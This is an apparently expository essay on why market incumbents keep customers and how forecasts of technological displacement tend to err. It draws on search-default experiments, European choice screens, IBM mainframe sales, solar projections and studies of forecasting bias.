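Statistics on market leaders show how often they lose their place, but not why customers stay. Customers may keep using the incumbent's product because they prefer it, wrongly believe the rival is worse, find switching too much trouble, or never think about switching. Sales figures look the same in all four cases, but a forecaster should expect different behavior in each. Researchers can tell these cases apart when they or a regulator change one thing that users face and keep the rest the same.

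### Paying Google users to try Bing

Google handles about 90 per cent of web searches worldwide. It is the default search engine in its own browser, Chrome, and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default elsewhere. Critics say these defaults keep rivals out, while Google says people choose it because it is better. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations with a field experiment on Americans who used Google or its nearest rival, Microsoft's Bing.

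They recruited participants in spring 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Everyone used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser on a desktop or laptop computer, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final sample had 1,461 people, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

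- The control group received instructions about bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got step-by-step help in setting it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default, with the same help as the active-choice group.

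The active-choice group shows which search engine people want when switching takes no effort and they have to think about the choice. The bonus group had to make the same choice after using Bing for two weeks, so any difference between these two groups comes from that experience. The default-change group also tried Bing, but its members had to remember on their own to go back to Google.

| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches while payments lasted | Bing's share near the end |
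|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Bonus, all amounts | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | 40% |

Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect. Bing's share in the active-choice group rose from 0.7 to 1.9 per cent immediately after the survey, so few Google users had been meaning to switch but putting it off.

Many more people switched when offered money. Bing's share during the two weeks was 31 per cent among people offered $1, 64 per cent among those offered $10 and 74 per cent among those offered $25. Many users evidently had only a weak preference for Google, but about a quarter would not give it up for $25.

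A third of those who switched for the money kept Bing when they were free to choose again. That fraction can't be applied to all Google users, because the people who refused the money probably liked Google most. The 22 per cent in the table is a fairer figure because it includes them. Participants who accepted the $10 offer also rated Bing higher after using it, which closed about a third of the gap they had seen between it and Google. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. Only the first answer implies a mistaken belief, since the second could mean that people come to like any search engine after using it for a fortnight. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the effect on market shares would be almost the same either way.

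In the default-change group, 81 per cent took the $10. Of those, 66 per cent were still using Bing a week later and 46 per cent after two months, though they had been paid to use it for only two days. Of the people who stayed, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they paid by having their extension reverse the order of the results on each page, so that the best links came last. Users lowered their ratings, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect might be as large as nine points. Even so, a large change in the quality of results changed far fewer people's choice of search engine than the default did.

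### Effort, mistaken beliefs and inattention

Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching search engines is less than half a cent per fortnight, based on the tiny gap between the control and active-choice groups. But they also estimate that 34 per cent of users are permanently inattentive, meaning that they keep whatever the default is and never reconsider.

Mistaken beliefs matter because so many people are close to indifferent. The median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it and $2.99 afterwards. A change of 21 cents looks trivial, but it is enough to carry a good many people across the line. The researchers used these estimates to simulate Bing's share under different conditions:

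| Condition | Bing's share among Chrome users | Bing's share of US desktop search |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2024 | 1% | 11% |
| Everyone chooses, with existing beliefs | 3% | 11% |
| Everyone knows how good both are, defaults unchanged | 12% | 20% |
| Everyone knows how good both are and chooses | 18% | 24% |
| Bing is the default | 46% | 50% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 18% | 26% |

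(The last column counts only Google and Bing, which together have 93 per cent of the market. It starts higher because most Edge users have Bing as their default.)

Two short formulas connect the rows for Chrome users. Let φ be the inattentive share, 34 per cent, and let S be the share who would pick Bing if they knew it well, 18 per cent. Then, ignoring the tiny switching cost,

Bing's share if Google is the default = (1 − φ)S = 0.66 × 18% ≈ 12%

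Bing's share if Bing is the default = φ + (1 − φ)S = 34% + 12% = 46%

The same preferences would give Bing a share of 12 or 46 per cent, depending on who sets the default. Its actual share is even lower, at 1 per cent, because most people have never tried Bing and underrate it. If a forecaster had let a sample of Chrome users try both engines and predicted Bing's share from the 18 per cent who preferred it, the forecast would have been about fourteen times too high.

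The few participants who started on Bing behaved differently. When the researchers asked them to choose, Google's share rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. Paying participants to use Google for two weeks left its share no higher, at 16 per cent, apparently because they already knew Google well. There were only 65 of these participants, in two groups, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that mistaken beliefs hold back an unfamiliar entrant more than a famous one. They also show that inattention protects the default product, even when it is the less popular one.

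The simulations depend on assumptions that the experiment can't test, most importantly that people who ignored their search engine for two months would ignore it for years. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually strongly to $10. The experiment excluded phones, as well as the chatbots that some people now use instead of a search engine. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

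### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators have tried the active-choice treatment on whole countries by requiring choice screens, which make users pick a browser or search engine from a list. In 2010 Microsoft had to show one to European users of Windows, which came with Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared Europe with other rich countries and estimated that the screen reduced Internet Explorer's share by about two percentage points. People were leaving Internet Explorer for Firefox and Chrome nearly everywhere, including where there was no choice screen.

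The next choice screen let people pick a search engine on Android phones, which run Google's operating system. It followed a 2018 European Commission decision against Google. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that Google lost less than one percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area, but more than ten in both Russia and Turkey, where the authorities had intervened differently.

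A working paper by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) describes how the measures differed in Europe, Russia and Turkey. In Europe, the choice screen appeared only when someone set up a new Android phone. In Russia, all Android users got a choice of Google, the popular Russian search engine Yandex and one other. Google also had to let phone makers preinstall rival search engines there, so the effect in Russia can't be attributed to the screen alone. Turkey's competition authority used no choice screen but changed Google's contracts so that phone makers could choose a different default search engine, and Huawei then chose Yandex.

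Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google would have lost about three percentage points of market share in Europe if every Android user had seen the choice screen. That is several times the actual loss but still far from displacement. Showing the list to more people achieves little unless it includes a rival they already know and like.

The Digital Markets Act, a European Union law on the largest technology companies, introduced new choice screens in March 2024. Vasquez Duque estimates that the law lowered Google's share of searches by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, report a result that seems to conflict with these small changes. From 15 months after the law took effect, the browser Firefox had 113 per cent more daily users on iPhones and iPads than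 it would otherwise have had, and 12 per cent more on Android.

The two results are compatible because Firefox started with so few users. It averaged fewer than 900,000 daily users on Apple's devices across the European Union between 2022 and 2025, so doubling that number hardly affects the market. In Vasquez Duque's data, Firefox and Opera gained more than any other browsers, but each gained less than half a percentage point. An entrant's user numbers can therefore grow rapidly while the incumbent loses almost none of its users.

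Counts of choices exaggerate the change further. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reports in *Six Million Selections Later* that people picked the browser on these screens six million times in about two years. Akesson and colleagues put the long-run gain at 26 per cent across all phones, or a little over a million people on an average of 4.8 million daily users. Some who picked Firefox were probably using it already, and others don't open it every day, but many must have gone back to their old browser. The European Commission (2026) said in its review of the law that users increasingly choose alternative browsers and search engines as defaults, which can be true while the market leaders keep nearly all of their share.

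The speed of the response also depended on who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened its browser, Safari, and after a later update showed it again to people who still had Safari as their default. The number of daily Firefox users on Apple's devices was about 12 per cent above the expected level in the first month and 43 per cent above it in the second. On Android the screen appeared mainly on new phones, and the effect was near zero at first and grew slowly as people replaced their old ones. An evaluation after three months would have missed most of the Android effect. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The data covered only Firefox's users and did not show which browsers they had left.

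### Health plans and electricity

Users don't pay for web search, so it's hard to measure what they lose by not switching. Two studies measured this loss in markets with clear prices.

The economist Benjamin Handel studied a large American employer that offered its staff several health plans. He published the study in 2013 and summarised it in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). When the premium for the most comprehensive plan rose, new employees had to choose a plan, while people hired a year earlier kept their existing plan unless they changed it. Each group had about 1,500 members, and the two were almost identical in age and other characteristics. The new employees were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan. Since the groups probably had similar needs, most of the difference must come from having a default. Handel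 estimated that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not changing plans.

Handel's comparison can't separate inattention from the considerable effort of understanding insurance, but technology forecasters can still copy the method. If new customers choose a rival far more often than similar customers who already have the incumbent's product, the existing customers are staying because of inertia, and the incumbent's overall share makes its position look stronger than it is. If new customers also choose the incumbent, there is less pent-up demand for the rival. The comparison works only when the two groups are similar. Start-ups buying their first database, for example, differ from banks in many ways besides not already having one.

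*Power to Choose?* (Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller, 2017) studies the retail electricity market in Texas. From January 2002, households in much of the state could buy electricity from any of several companies, though each household started with the retail arm of its old utility. The same wires delivered the same power whichever company sent the bill, and the state ran a website where people could compare prices and switch. Switching was free, took about 15 minutes, and would have saved the average household around $100 in the first year. After more than four years, the incumbent still had over 60 per cent of the market in the area studied.

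The researchers had monthly records for about 192,000 homes but could not see who had looked at other offers, so they modelled each month in two steps, first whether a household looked and then which supplier it chose if it did. They estimated that the incumbent's customers looked in only about 2 per cent of months. Those who did look valued the old utility's name at about $60 a month in the early years and less than $15 by the fifth year, presumably because they were learning that the new suppliers were just as reliable. Moving to the cheapest supplier would have saved about $12 a month on average, so a household that valued the old utility's name could look at the prices and still stay.

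By these estimates, about 1 per cent of the incumbent's customers left each month, half of the 2 per cent who looked. At that rate, about 60 per cent (0.99⁵¹) would remain after the 51 months of the study, close to the share the incumbent actually kept. If every household that looked had left, 36 per cent would still have remained, and the incumbent would have taken almost three years to lose half its customers. Better offers from rivals could have shortened that time only if they also made more people look.

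People were most likely to look for alternatives after a large summer bill. Forecasters should therefore consider both the rival's quality and events that make users rethink their choice, such as a price rise or a serious failure.

Some differences between electricity and most technology make switching slower, and others make it faster. A new phone or program can do things the old one can't, which gives people a reason to look at it that they don't have with slightly cheaper electricity. But electricity customers had no files to move and nothing to learn. The Texas regulator also deliberately set the incumbent's price high enough to attract competitors, while a technology company can usually cut its price when it starts to lose customers.

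### From preference to speed

A comparison test shows how many people prefer a product once they have used it. A forecast of sales also needs the rate at which people try it. Let r be the share of the incumbent's users who would switch after a trial, and t the chance that a user who hasn't yet tried the rival does so in a given year. After T years, the share who have switched is

r × (1 − (1 − t)^T)

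Suppose that 60 per cent of users prefer the entrant's product in a fair test, and that each year 20 per cent of those who haven't tried it do so. The entrant then has 12 per cent of users after one year, 29 per cent after three and 54 per cent after ten. Someone who read the test result as a forecast would expect a majority at once. Raising the share who prefer the product from 60 to 70 per cent, which might take years of engineering, adds five points by the third year. Doubling the share who try it each year to 40 per cent adds 18.

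The entrant's owner can raise t with advertising or free trials, but the fastest way is to make the product the default, because people then try it without deciding to. This happened in Turkey. In Allcott's simulation, Bing gains 39 points of the American desktop market, but many of the people it gains would rather have Google, and their losses are large enough to make the average loss $73 per user a year. Share won this way can disappear just as quickly if the default changes back. A contract that sets the default on a hundred million devices deserves more attention from a forecaster than a benchmark score, and such contracts often have known end dates.

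### Firms that buy by contract

None of these experiments shows how fast companies replace software, servers or other equipment. Allcott and colleagues note that their participants probably didn't sign up on computers managed by an employer, so the study may underestimate the cost of switching away from an institution's defaults. Half a cent is a fair price for changing a browser setting, but not for moving ten years of customer records, rewriting the programs that read them, retraining staff and passing a security review.

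Short experiments can also miss customers who will switch later. If a company's customers have three-year contracts that end at evenly spread dates, only one contract in eighteen would come up for renewal during a two-month study. Customers who had already decided to leave, but whose contracts ended after the study, would look the same as those who planned to stay.

A further problem with company trials of a new product is that the volunteers are usually the employees who wanted it. They can show that the product works, but the people who decide on the contract may be in another department and weigh costs that the volunteers never see. After a successful trial, the company may also buy the new product and keep paying for the old one.

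Companies may not be slower in every respect. Their purchasing departments compare offers, so a smaller share of firms than of households should be permanently inattentive, at least when a contract is due for renewal. Because a company can move its whole staff at once, sales to firms may stay unchanged for long periods and then fall suddenly when a large account leaves. The smooth response of 1,461 individuals cannot show this pattern.

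## How past forecasts turned out, and why forecasters err

A forecaster who knows how slowly people and companies switch could allow for it and still get a date right. We can only tell whether forecasters do this by comparing old forecasts with later events. The few people who have done so mostly checked predictions about the growth of new products, because hardly anyone predicts the date of an incumbent's fall.

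### Growth markets that failed to appear

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College, collected old predictions of new markets for his book *Megamistakes* (1989). According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, he surveyed dozens of sources, including corporate studies from the 1960s, *Newsweek*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week*. Many of the forecasts gave dates and dollar figures, so Schnaars could compare them with the markets that later existed. Only about 20 per cent proved accurate. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* describes an earlier article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson, which covered twenty years of forecasts and found that fewer than one in four were accurate.

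Four of the book's cases give an idea of the errors:

| Product | Forecast | Outcome by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Fax machine | 1968: sales of 500,000 within a few years, with 4,000 in business use | Sales reached nearly 300,000 a year in 1987 |
| Picture telephone | 1969: 3 million in use in the United States by 1985 | Very few customers |
| Moving walkway | 1972: a $6 billion business in the 1980s | No such market |
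| Computerphone (a desk telephone with a computer inside) | 1984: $1 billion a year within a few years | No such market |

The fax forecast came true about twenty years late, once the machines had become cheap and fast. People now make video calls and carry computers that are also telephones, but on smartphones, which the makers of picture telephones and computerphones were not building. For a company deciding whether to build a factory, a market that arrives twenty years late is about as bad as one that never arrives. But the difference matters when judging whether forecasters overestimate speed, and Schnaars's 20 per cent figure does not separate the two cases.

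Schnaars blamed most of the failures on forecasters who were more interested in the technology than in its buyers. The picture telephone worked, and visitors to the 1964 World's Fair loved it, but it had to compete with the ordinary telephone, which was much cheaper and good enough for most calls. People who needed to meet in person still travelled. Schnaars advised asking who the customers are, what they gain over the product they already have, whether they must change their habits, and whether the benefit justifies the price. He and Berenson also blamed the "spirit of the times", meaning that forecasters working in the same years shared the same enthusiasms, so interviewing more of them would not have helped much.

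Successful products also spread slowly. Companies began selling video recorders and microwave ovens soon after the Second World War, and both took more than twenty years to reach a mass market.

The 20 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because Schnaars looked for forecasts of growth markets, and a collection of exciting predictions will contain more overestimates than a collection of all predictions would. It also leaves out products that grew without anyone forecasting it. The figure depends, too, on how late or how small a market can be before the forecast counts as wrong. Schnaars and Mohr (1988) found much better results when they checked *Business Week*'s yearly industry outlooks, 80 per cent of which correctly foresaw an industry's general direction over the coming year. That is a much easier task than forecasting the size of a new market ten years ahead.

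### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast separately on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst), with "Not Yet" in the middle. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 per cent met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and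 the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. That sentence is ambiguous, so Luke Muehlhauser checked it against the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or odds from 1:5 to 5:1 (probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent). If they thought the 100 innovations were more likely than these, they must have put each of them above 83 per cent. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, but noted that vague wording made many items hard to grade and that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for a comparison.

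The choice of grader affects the result here less than one might fear. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, regraded the list by himself and judged that 49 per cent had clearly occurred and another 25 per cent had come close. His reviews of his own and colleagues' forecasts had produced about 67 per cent, but those were different forecasts, and people may grade their own more generously.

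Albright's result shows that Kahn and Wiener expected too much by 2000, but not that forecasters usually expect things too soon. Every item on the list had the same deadline and no earliest date, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 counts as a success even if Kahn and Wiener would have guessed a date decades later. A forecast fails only if the innovation arrives after the deadline or never. Auditing such a list can therefore measure overconfidence but can't identify forecasts that were too slow.

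### The exception for computing

Albright divided the 100 forecasts into nine fields, such as health, defence, materials, and computers and communication. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to two trends that had begun by 1967 and continued for decades, the rise in computing power and the fall in its cost. Cheaper computers also made it cheaper to experiment, which drew in more people and helped to keep the trends going.

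Schnaars made the same exception for computing, which he judged to be the one industry where even boastful forecasts had regularly come true. He thought a steady direction of change mattered more to a forecaster than its speed. One of his examples was a 1962 prediction by the computer pioneer John Mauchly that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. That was arguably some years early, since few people carried a computer in their pocket before the 1990s.

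This exception is a problem for the view that forecasters expect change too soon, because most current predictions of displacement concern computers and software. Failed forecasts about moving walkways and hibernation are not a good reason to doubt that software will keep improving. But the successful forecasts described what computers would do and how widely people would use them, which did not require an older product to lose its market. Kahn and Wiener's prediction that businesses would use computers everywhere could come true whether or not those computers were mainframes.

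### The last mainframe

Alsop's forecast that the mainframe would be gone by 1996 came from the field with the best forecasting record, and it rested on a real trend, since networks of small computers were cheap and improving fast. His deadline passed more than thirty years ago, and his mistake became well enough known for IBM to use it. The Computer History Museum's catalogue lists an IBM photograph titled *Stewart Alsop eating his words*, dated 2001, a year before he admitted he was wrong.

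Alsop missed IBM's response. In the mid-1990s the company rebuilt its mainframes around the kind of cheap chip technology that had made small computers a threat, and it cut prices. Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive from 1993, wrote in *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* (2002) that the price of a unit of mainframe processing fell from $63,000 to less than $2,500 in seven years. The capacity IBM shipped fell by 15 per cent in 1993 and grew by 41 per cent in 1994, the year Alsop described as the mainframe's last gasp. Revenue was falling largely because each unit of computing cost less, which an observer who watched only revenue could easily mistake for customers leaving. Customers also had decades of working mainframe programs that were expensive and risky to rewrite.

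IBM reports year-over-year growth for its mainframe line, IBM Z, each quarter. The latest model, the z17, went on sale in June 2025. Compounding two years' growth rates gives the change over two years, which removes part of the effect of that launch.

| Quarter | Mainframe revenue against a year earlier | Against two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | −6% | |
| Second, 2025 | +70% | |
| Third, 2025 | +61% | |
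| Fourth, 2025 | +67% | |
| First, 2026 | +51% | +42% |
| Second, 2026 | −42% | −1% |
| Third, 2026 | −20% | +29% |

Meanwhile, investors made a new prediction of the mainframe's decline. Banks, insurers and governments wrote many of their mainframe programs in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. On 23 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, could automate most of the work of exploring and analysing old COBOL systems before modernising them. IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent that day, the largest daily drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). In the earlier model's terms, investors had concluded that the switching cost, s, was about to fall.

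IBM (2026) reported that mainframe revenue for the quarter that included that day was 51 per cent higher than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the investors were wrong, because companies decide on such purchases months in advance. In the second quarter, IBM reported that mainframe revenue fell 42 per cent and revenue from Transaction Processing, software that runs largely on mainframes, fell 8 per cent. When the company warned of the shortfall in July, its shares fell 25 per cent, the largest one-day drop in its history.

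Some of the fall came from comparing against the quarter in which the z17 went on sale. IBM had expected a decline for that reason, but not such a large one. Krishna (2026), IBM's chief executive, explained in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* that in the last weeks of June customers had moved spending to servers, storage and memory, which were scarce and about to become more expensive, and that several large deals had been delayed. He did not mention COBOL tools. Analysts gave a similar explanation in Sataua's *‘We did not adapt and move quickly enough’* (2026). One of them, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, said that the delayed mainframe purchases showed "the AI pull" on company budgets.

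On this account, AI hurt mainframe sales by competing for the same money, not by replacing the machines. A company that postpones an upgrade to buy AI servers still runs its payments on the old mainframe. Krishna reported that customers with 85 per cent of the installed capacity were keeping or increasing it. He had an interest in reassuring investors, and the figure implies that customers with the other 15 per cent were cutting back by an unstated amount. IBM's executives called the weakness temporary, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

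Third-quarter results gave them some support. IBM reported that Transaction Processing grew 9 per cent and that the fall in mainframe revenue narrowed to 20 per cent. Wheatley (2026), in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back*, pointed out that total revenue grew 5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent in the first quarter.

Two quarters are too short a time to tell whether AI tools will eventually move COBOL programs off mainframes. Such a project would take a bank years, and the same tools can also make the programs easier to maintain where they are. Share prices reflect profits far into the future, so investors in February may still prove right. But IBM's sales so far give no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. The best early sign of that would be a fall in installed capacity, rather than one bad quarter after a record launch.

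### Forecasts that were too slow

Solar power is the best-documented case of the opposite error, underestimating how fast a technology will spread. *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks*, published by strategy+business, reports that the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the International Energy Agency's annual long-range projections with the actual growth of solar and found that they had lagged far behind it for 15 years in a row. The projections showed steady growth, while the industry kept growing faster.

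A rough calculation shows how far a forecast can fall short if it assumes constant yearly installations. In 2010 the world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, which brought the total to about 40. At that rate, the total would have reached 278 gigawatts by 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 1,865, nearly seven times as much, which means total capacity grew by about 32 per cent a year.

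The energy agency says its scenarios work out the consequences of existing and announced policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of one year's scenario, but it does not explain why the error was in the same direction 15 times. Other forecasters erred too. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none exceeded 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, a cost of $100 would fall to $77 at the average projected rate and to $20 at the actual one.

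The usual example from telephones is a study that the consultancy McKinsey did for AT&T in the early 1980s. McKinsey reportedly estimated that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. Retellings differ on whether the figure was for the United States or the world, and the original is not public, so the details are uncertain. Either way, the forecast was far too low. American subscribers alone passed 900,000 in 1987 and reached about 109 million in 2000.

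The consultants' reasons were sensible at the time. Handsets were heavy, batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls were expensive. But like the engineers Henderson interviewed about lithography, they treated the current product's faults as fixed. AT&T later paid more than $11 billion for a mobile phone company, which suggests how much an underestimate can cost an incumbent.

In both cases forecasters underestimated how fast the new product would grow, yet it was slow to displace the old one. Solar panels supplied only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. American mobile subscriptions overtook landlines in the mid-2000s, about twenty years after the first commercial network opened, and the share of American homes with only mobile phones did not reach half until 2016. Someone who had correctly forecast 109 million mobile subscribers could still have wrongly inferred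 that the landline would be gone by 2000.

### Whether the errors lean one way

These records do not settle whether forecasters tend to overestimate the speed of change, because each collection of forecasts is biased in one direction. Kahn and Wiener's list could be wrong only by predicting change too early. Schnaars gathered predictions of growth from the business press in an optimistic period. The solar projections came from energy planners, who have to maintain a reliable supply and are cautious about new sources.

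*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, suggests that educated opinion in any period nearly always underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but tend to expect it too soon. This is an impression rather than a count, but it fits the cases above. Enthusiasts overestimated products that had hardly begun to sell, such as the picture telephone. Official bodies and consultants underestimated products that were already growing or about to grow, often by extending recent trends in a straight line.

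Forecasters' errors also depend on what they are forecasting. They have most clearly underestimated change when predicting costs and numbers of users. Forecasts that give a date for an incumbent's fall are rarer, and those already described, from Alsop's prediction about mainframes to the repeated predictions of the end of optical lithography, were mostly too early. Some erred the other way, such as the analysts who thought music stores would survive digital files. The evidence that forecasters expect change too soon is therefore reasonable for displacement but poor for technology in general, and it comes from a few dozen remembered cases, not a sample chosen in advance.

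Later dates would have improved most forecasts of displacement, but moving the growth forecasts later too would have made the solar projections worse.

### The inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. He asked each member to estimate when they would finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked an expert in the group, who had just given an estimate in that range, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he judged this team slightly below average. The team still carried on, and finished eight years later.

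Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to distinguish two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view considers the plan and obstacles of the case and imagines how it will unfold, while someone who takes the outside view ignores these details and looks up a base rate for similar cases. The inside view leads people into the planning fallacy because the details of their own case seem more informative than the base rate.

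The inside view misleads forecasters partly because each step in a plan looks likely by itself. Suppose a new product needs five things before customers can use it fully, such as a supplier, a safety approval and trained staff, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready within three years. If they are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A forecaster who considers each step separately will find no reason to doubt a schedule that will fail about two times out of three. Lithography tools, for example, have been delayed by waiting for a resist.

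Experiments have found the same optimism. In a 1994 study, Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and took 56. The researchers also found that people underestimate how long they will take, but not how long others will take. This suggests that the inside view explains the optimism of founders, engineers and investors with a stake in the product better than it explains the optimism of journalists without one. Outsiders can still pick up an insider's optimistic schedule by reporting it, though.

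### The market-entry game

Founders also have to judge how they compare with their rivals. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) with a game that imitates starting a business. In each round, 12 to 16 players decided at the same time, without talking, whether to enter a market that had room for only 2, 4, 6 or 8 successful firms. All the players knew this number.

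The game ranked those who entered. The top c shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks, and everyone below them lost $10. Staying out cost nothing. If E players entered, the entrants' combined profit was therefore

total profit = 50 − 10(E − c)

The entrants' combined profit is zero when there are five more of them than the market has room for. If it has room for four firms, nine entrants would break even as a group, and twelve would lose a total of $30.

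Camerer and Lovallo changed only how the game ranked players. Chance set the ranks in some rounds, while in others they depended on players' scores on puzzles or trivia questions, which they answered after all the rounds were over. The stakes and the number of places were the same, so any extra entry in the skill rounds had to come from players' beliefs about their own ability.

More players entered when skill decided the ranks, so entrants earned less. The difference was much larger in sessions whose volunteers had learned beforehand that skill at trivia would pay. They had come because they thought they were good at trivia, and forgot that everyone else in the room had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. The players also guessed how many others would enter, accurately enough to rule out the explanation that they had not expected competition.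 Many entered even though they expected the average entrant to lose money, because they thought they would do better than average.

This result agrees with the high failure rate of new firms, and it explains why several challengers to one incumbent may each sincerely predict that they will win. If eight start-ups each put their chance at 50 per cent, their estimates add up to four winners in a market with one first place. However, the game has no incumbent and no dates, and the players were students risking $10, so it supports a claim about who expects to succeed but does not directly support one about how soon.

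### What forecasting tournaments show

People who forecast for a score, with no product to sell, make different mistakes. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes an example from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011. The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked some forecasters how likely the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months.

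| Forecasters | Fall within 3 months | Fall within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters (the most accurate few per cent) | 15% | 24% |

The ordinary participants gave almost the same probability that Assad would fall within three months as within six. If the chance were 40 per cent over three months, at a constant hazard rate it would be 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, over six. They seem to have judged whether Assad was in trouble and ignored the time limit. The superforecasters' 15 per cent for three months implies 28 per cent for six, close to the 24 per cent they gave. Assad fell in December 2024, at least nine years after the participants made these forecasts.

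A forecaster who makes this mistake about a company will be right that the incumbent is in trouble but will overstate the chance of its fall, most of all when the deadline is short. We would expect this pattern if people overestimate the speed of displacement. The evidence is only one question about one ruler, but the mistake is easy to test for. A researcher can ask for the chance of a fall within one year and within five, and see whether the answers differ enough.

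On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, roughly six in ten yes-or-no questions resolve "no". That figure alone does not show that less happens than forecasters expect, though people often cite such figures as evidence of it. "No" does not always mean no change, since a question may ask whether a leader will still be first next year. Users also write questions about things that seem uncertain and leave out the many incumbents that face no threat, so "no change" must be more common than six in ten across all markets. The forecasters would have a bias towards change only if they had given "yes" more than a 40 per cent chance on average. The figure is more useful as a starting point for somebody who knows nothing else about a question.

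Tournaments have also produced large underestimates. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI systems' scores on four tests by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent on competition mathematics problems, and the best system reached 50. They expected 57 per cent on a broad knowledge test, and the result was 67.5. Progress on a third test, of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference, was slightly slower than they expected. These forecasters had no product to promote, and their largest error was an underestimate. But test scores relate to the start of the list of seven events, when a better product exists. A forecaster can underestimate progress at that stage and still overestimate how soon customers will leave the old product.

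### What forecasters gain by being early

Many published forecasts come from people whose income depends on them. Influencer Relations, a blog for companies that deal with industry analysts, points out that many forecasters are advocates of the technology and that vendors' demand for confident growth figures is hard to resist. A company raising money or selling a new product can quote a forecast of a huge market, while a forecast of slow growth has few buyers. The blog's example is Itanium, an Intel server chip whose sales forecast the research firm IDC lowered repeatedly over four years. Each revision made the forecast more accurate, but customers had the early figures when they were deciding what to buy.

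Incentives don't explain every analyst's error. Itanium's rivals improved, as old technologies often do, and an honest analyst could have missed that. Incentives may not explain Gartner's well-known forecast that use of traditional search engines would fall by a quarter by 2026, either. Incumbents have an incentive to understate the speed of displacement, so IBM's assurance that weak mainframe sales were temporary deserves as much scrutiny as a start-up's sales plan.

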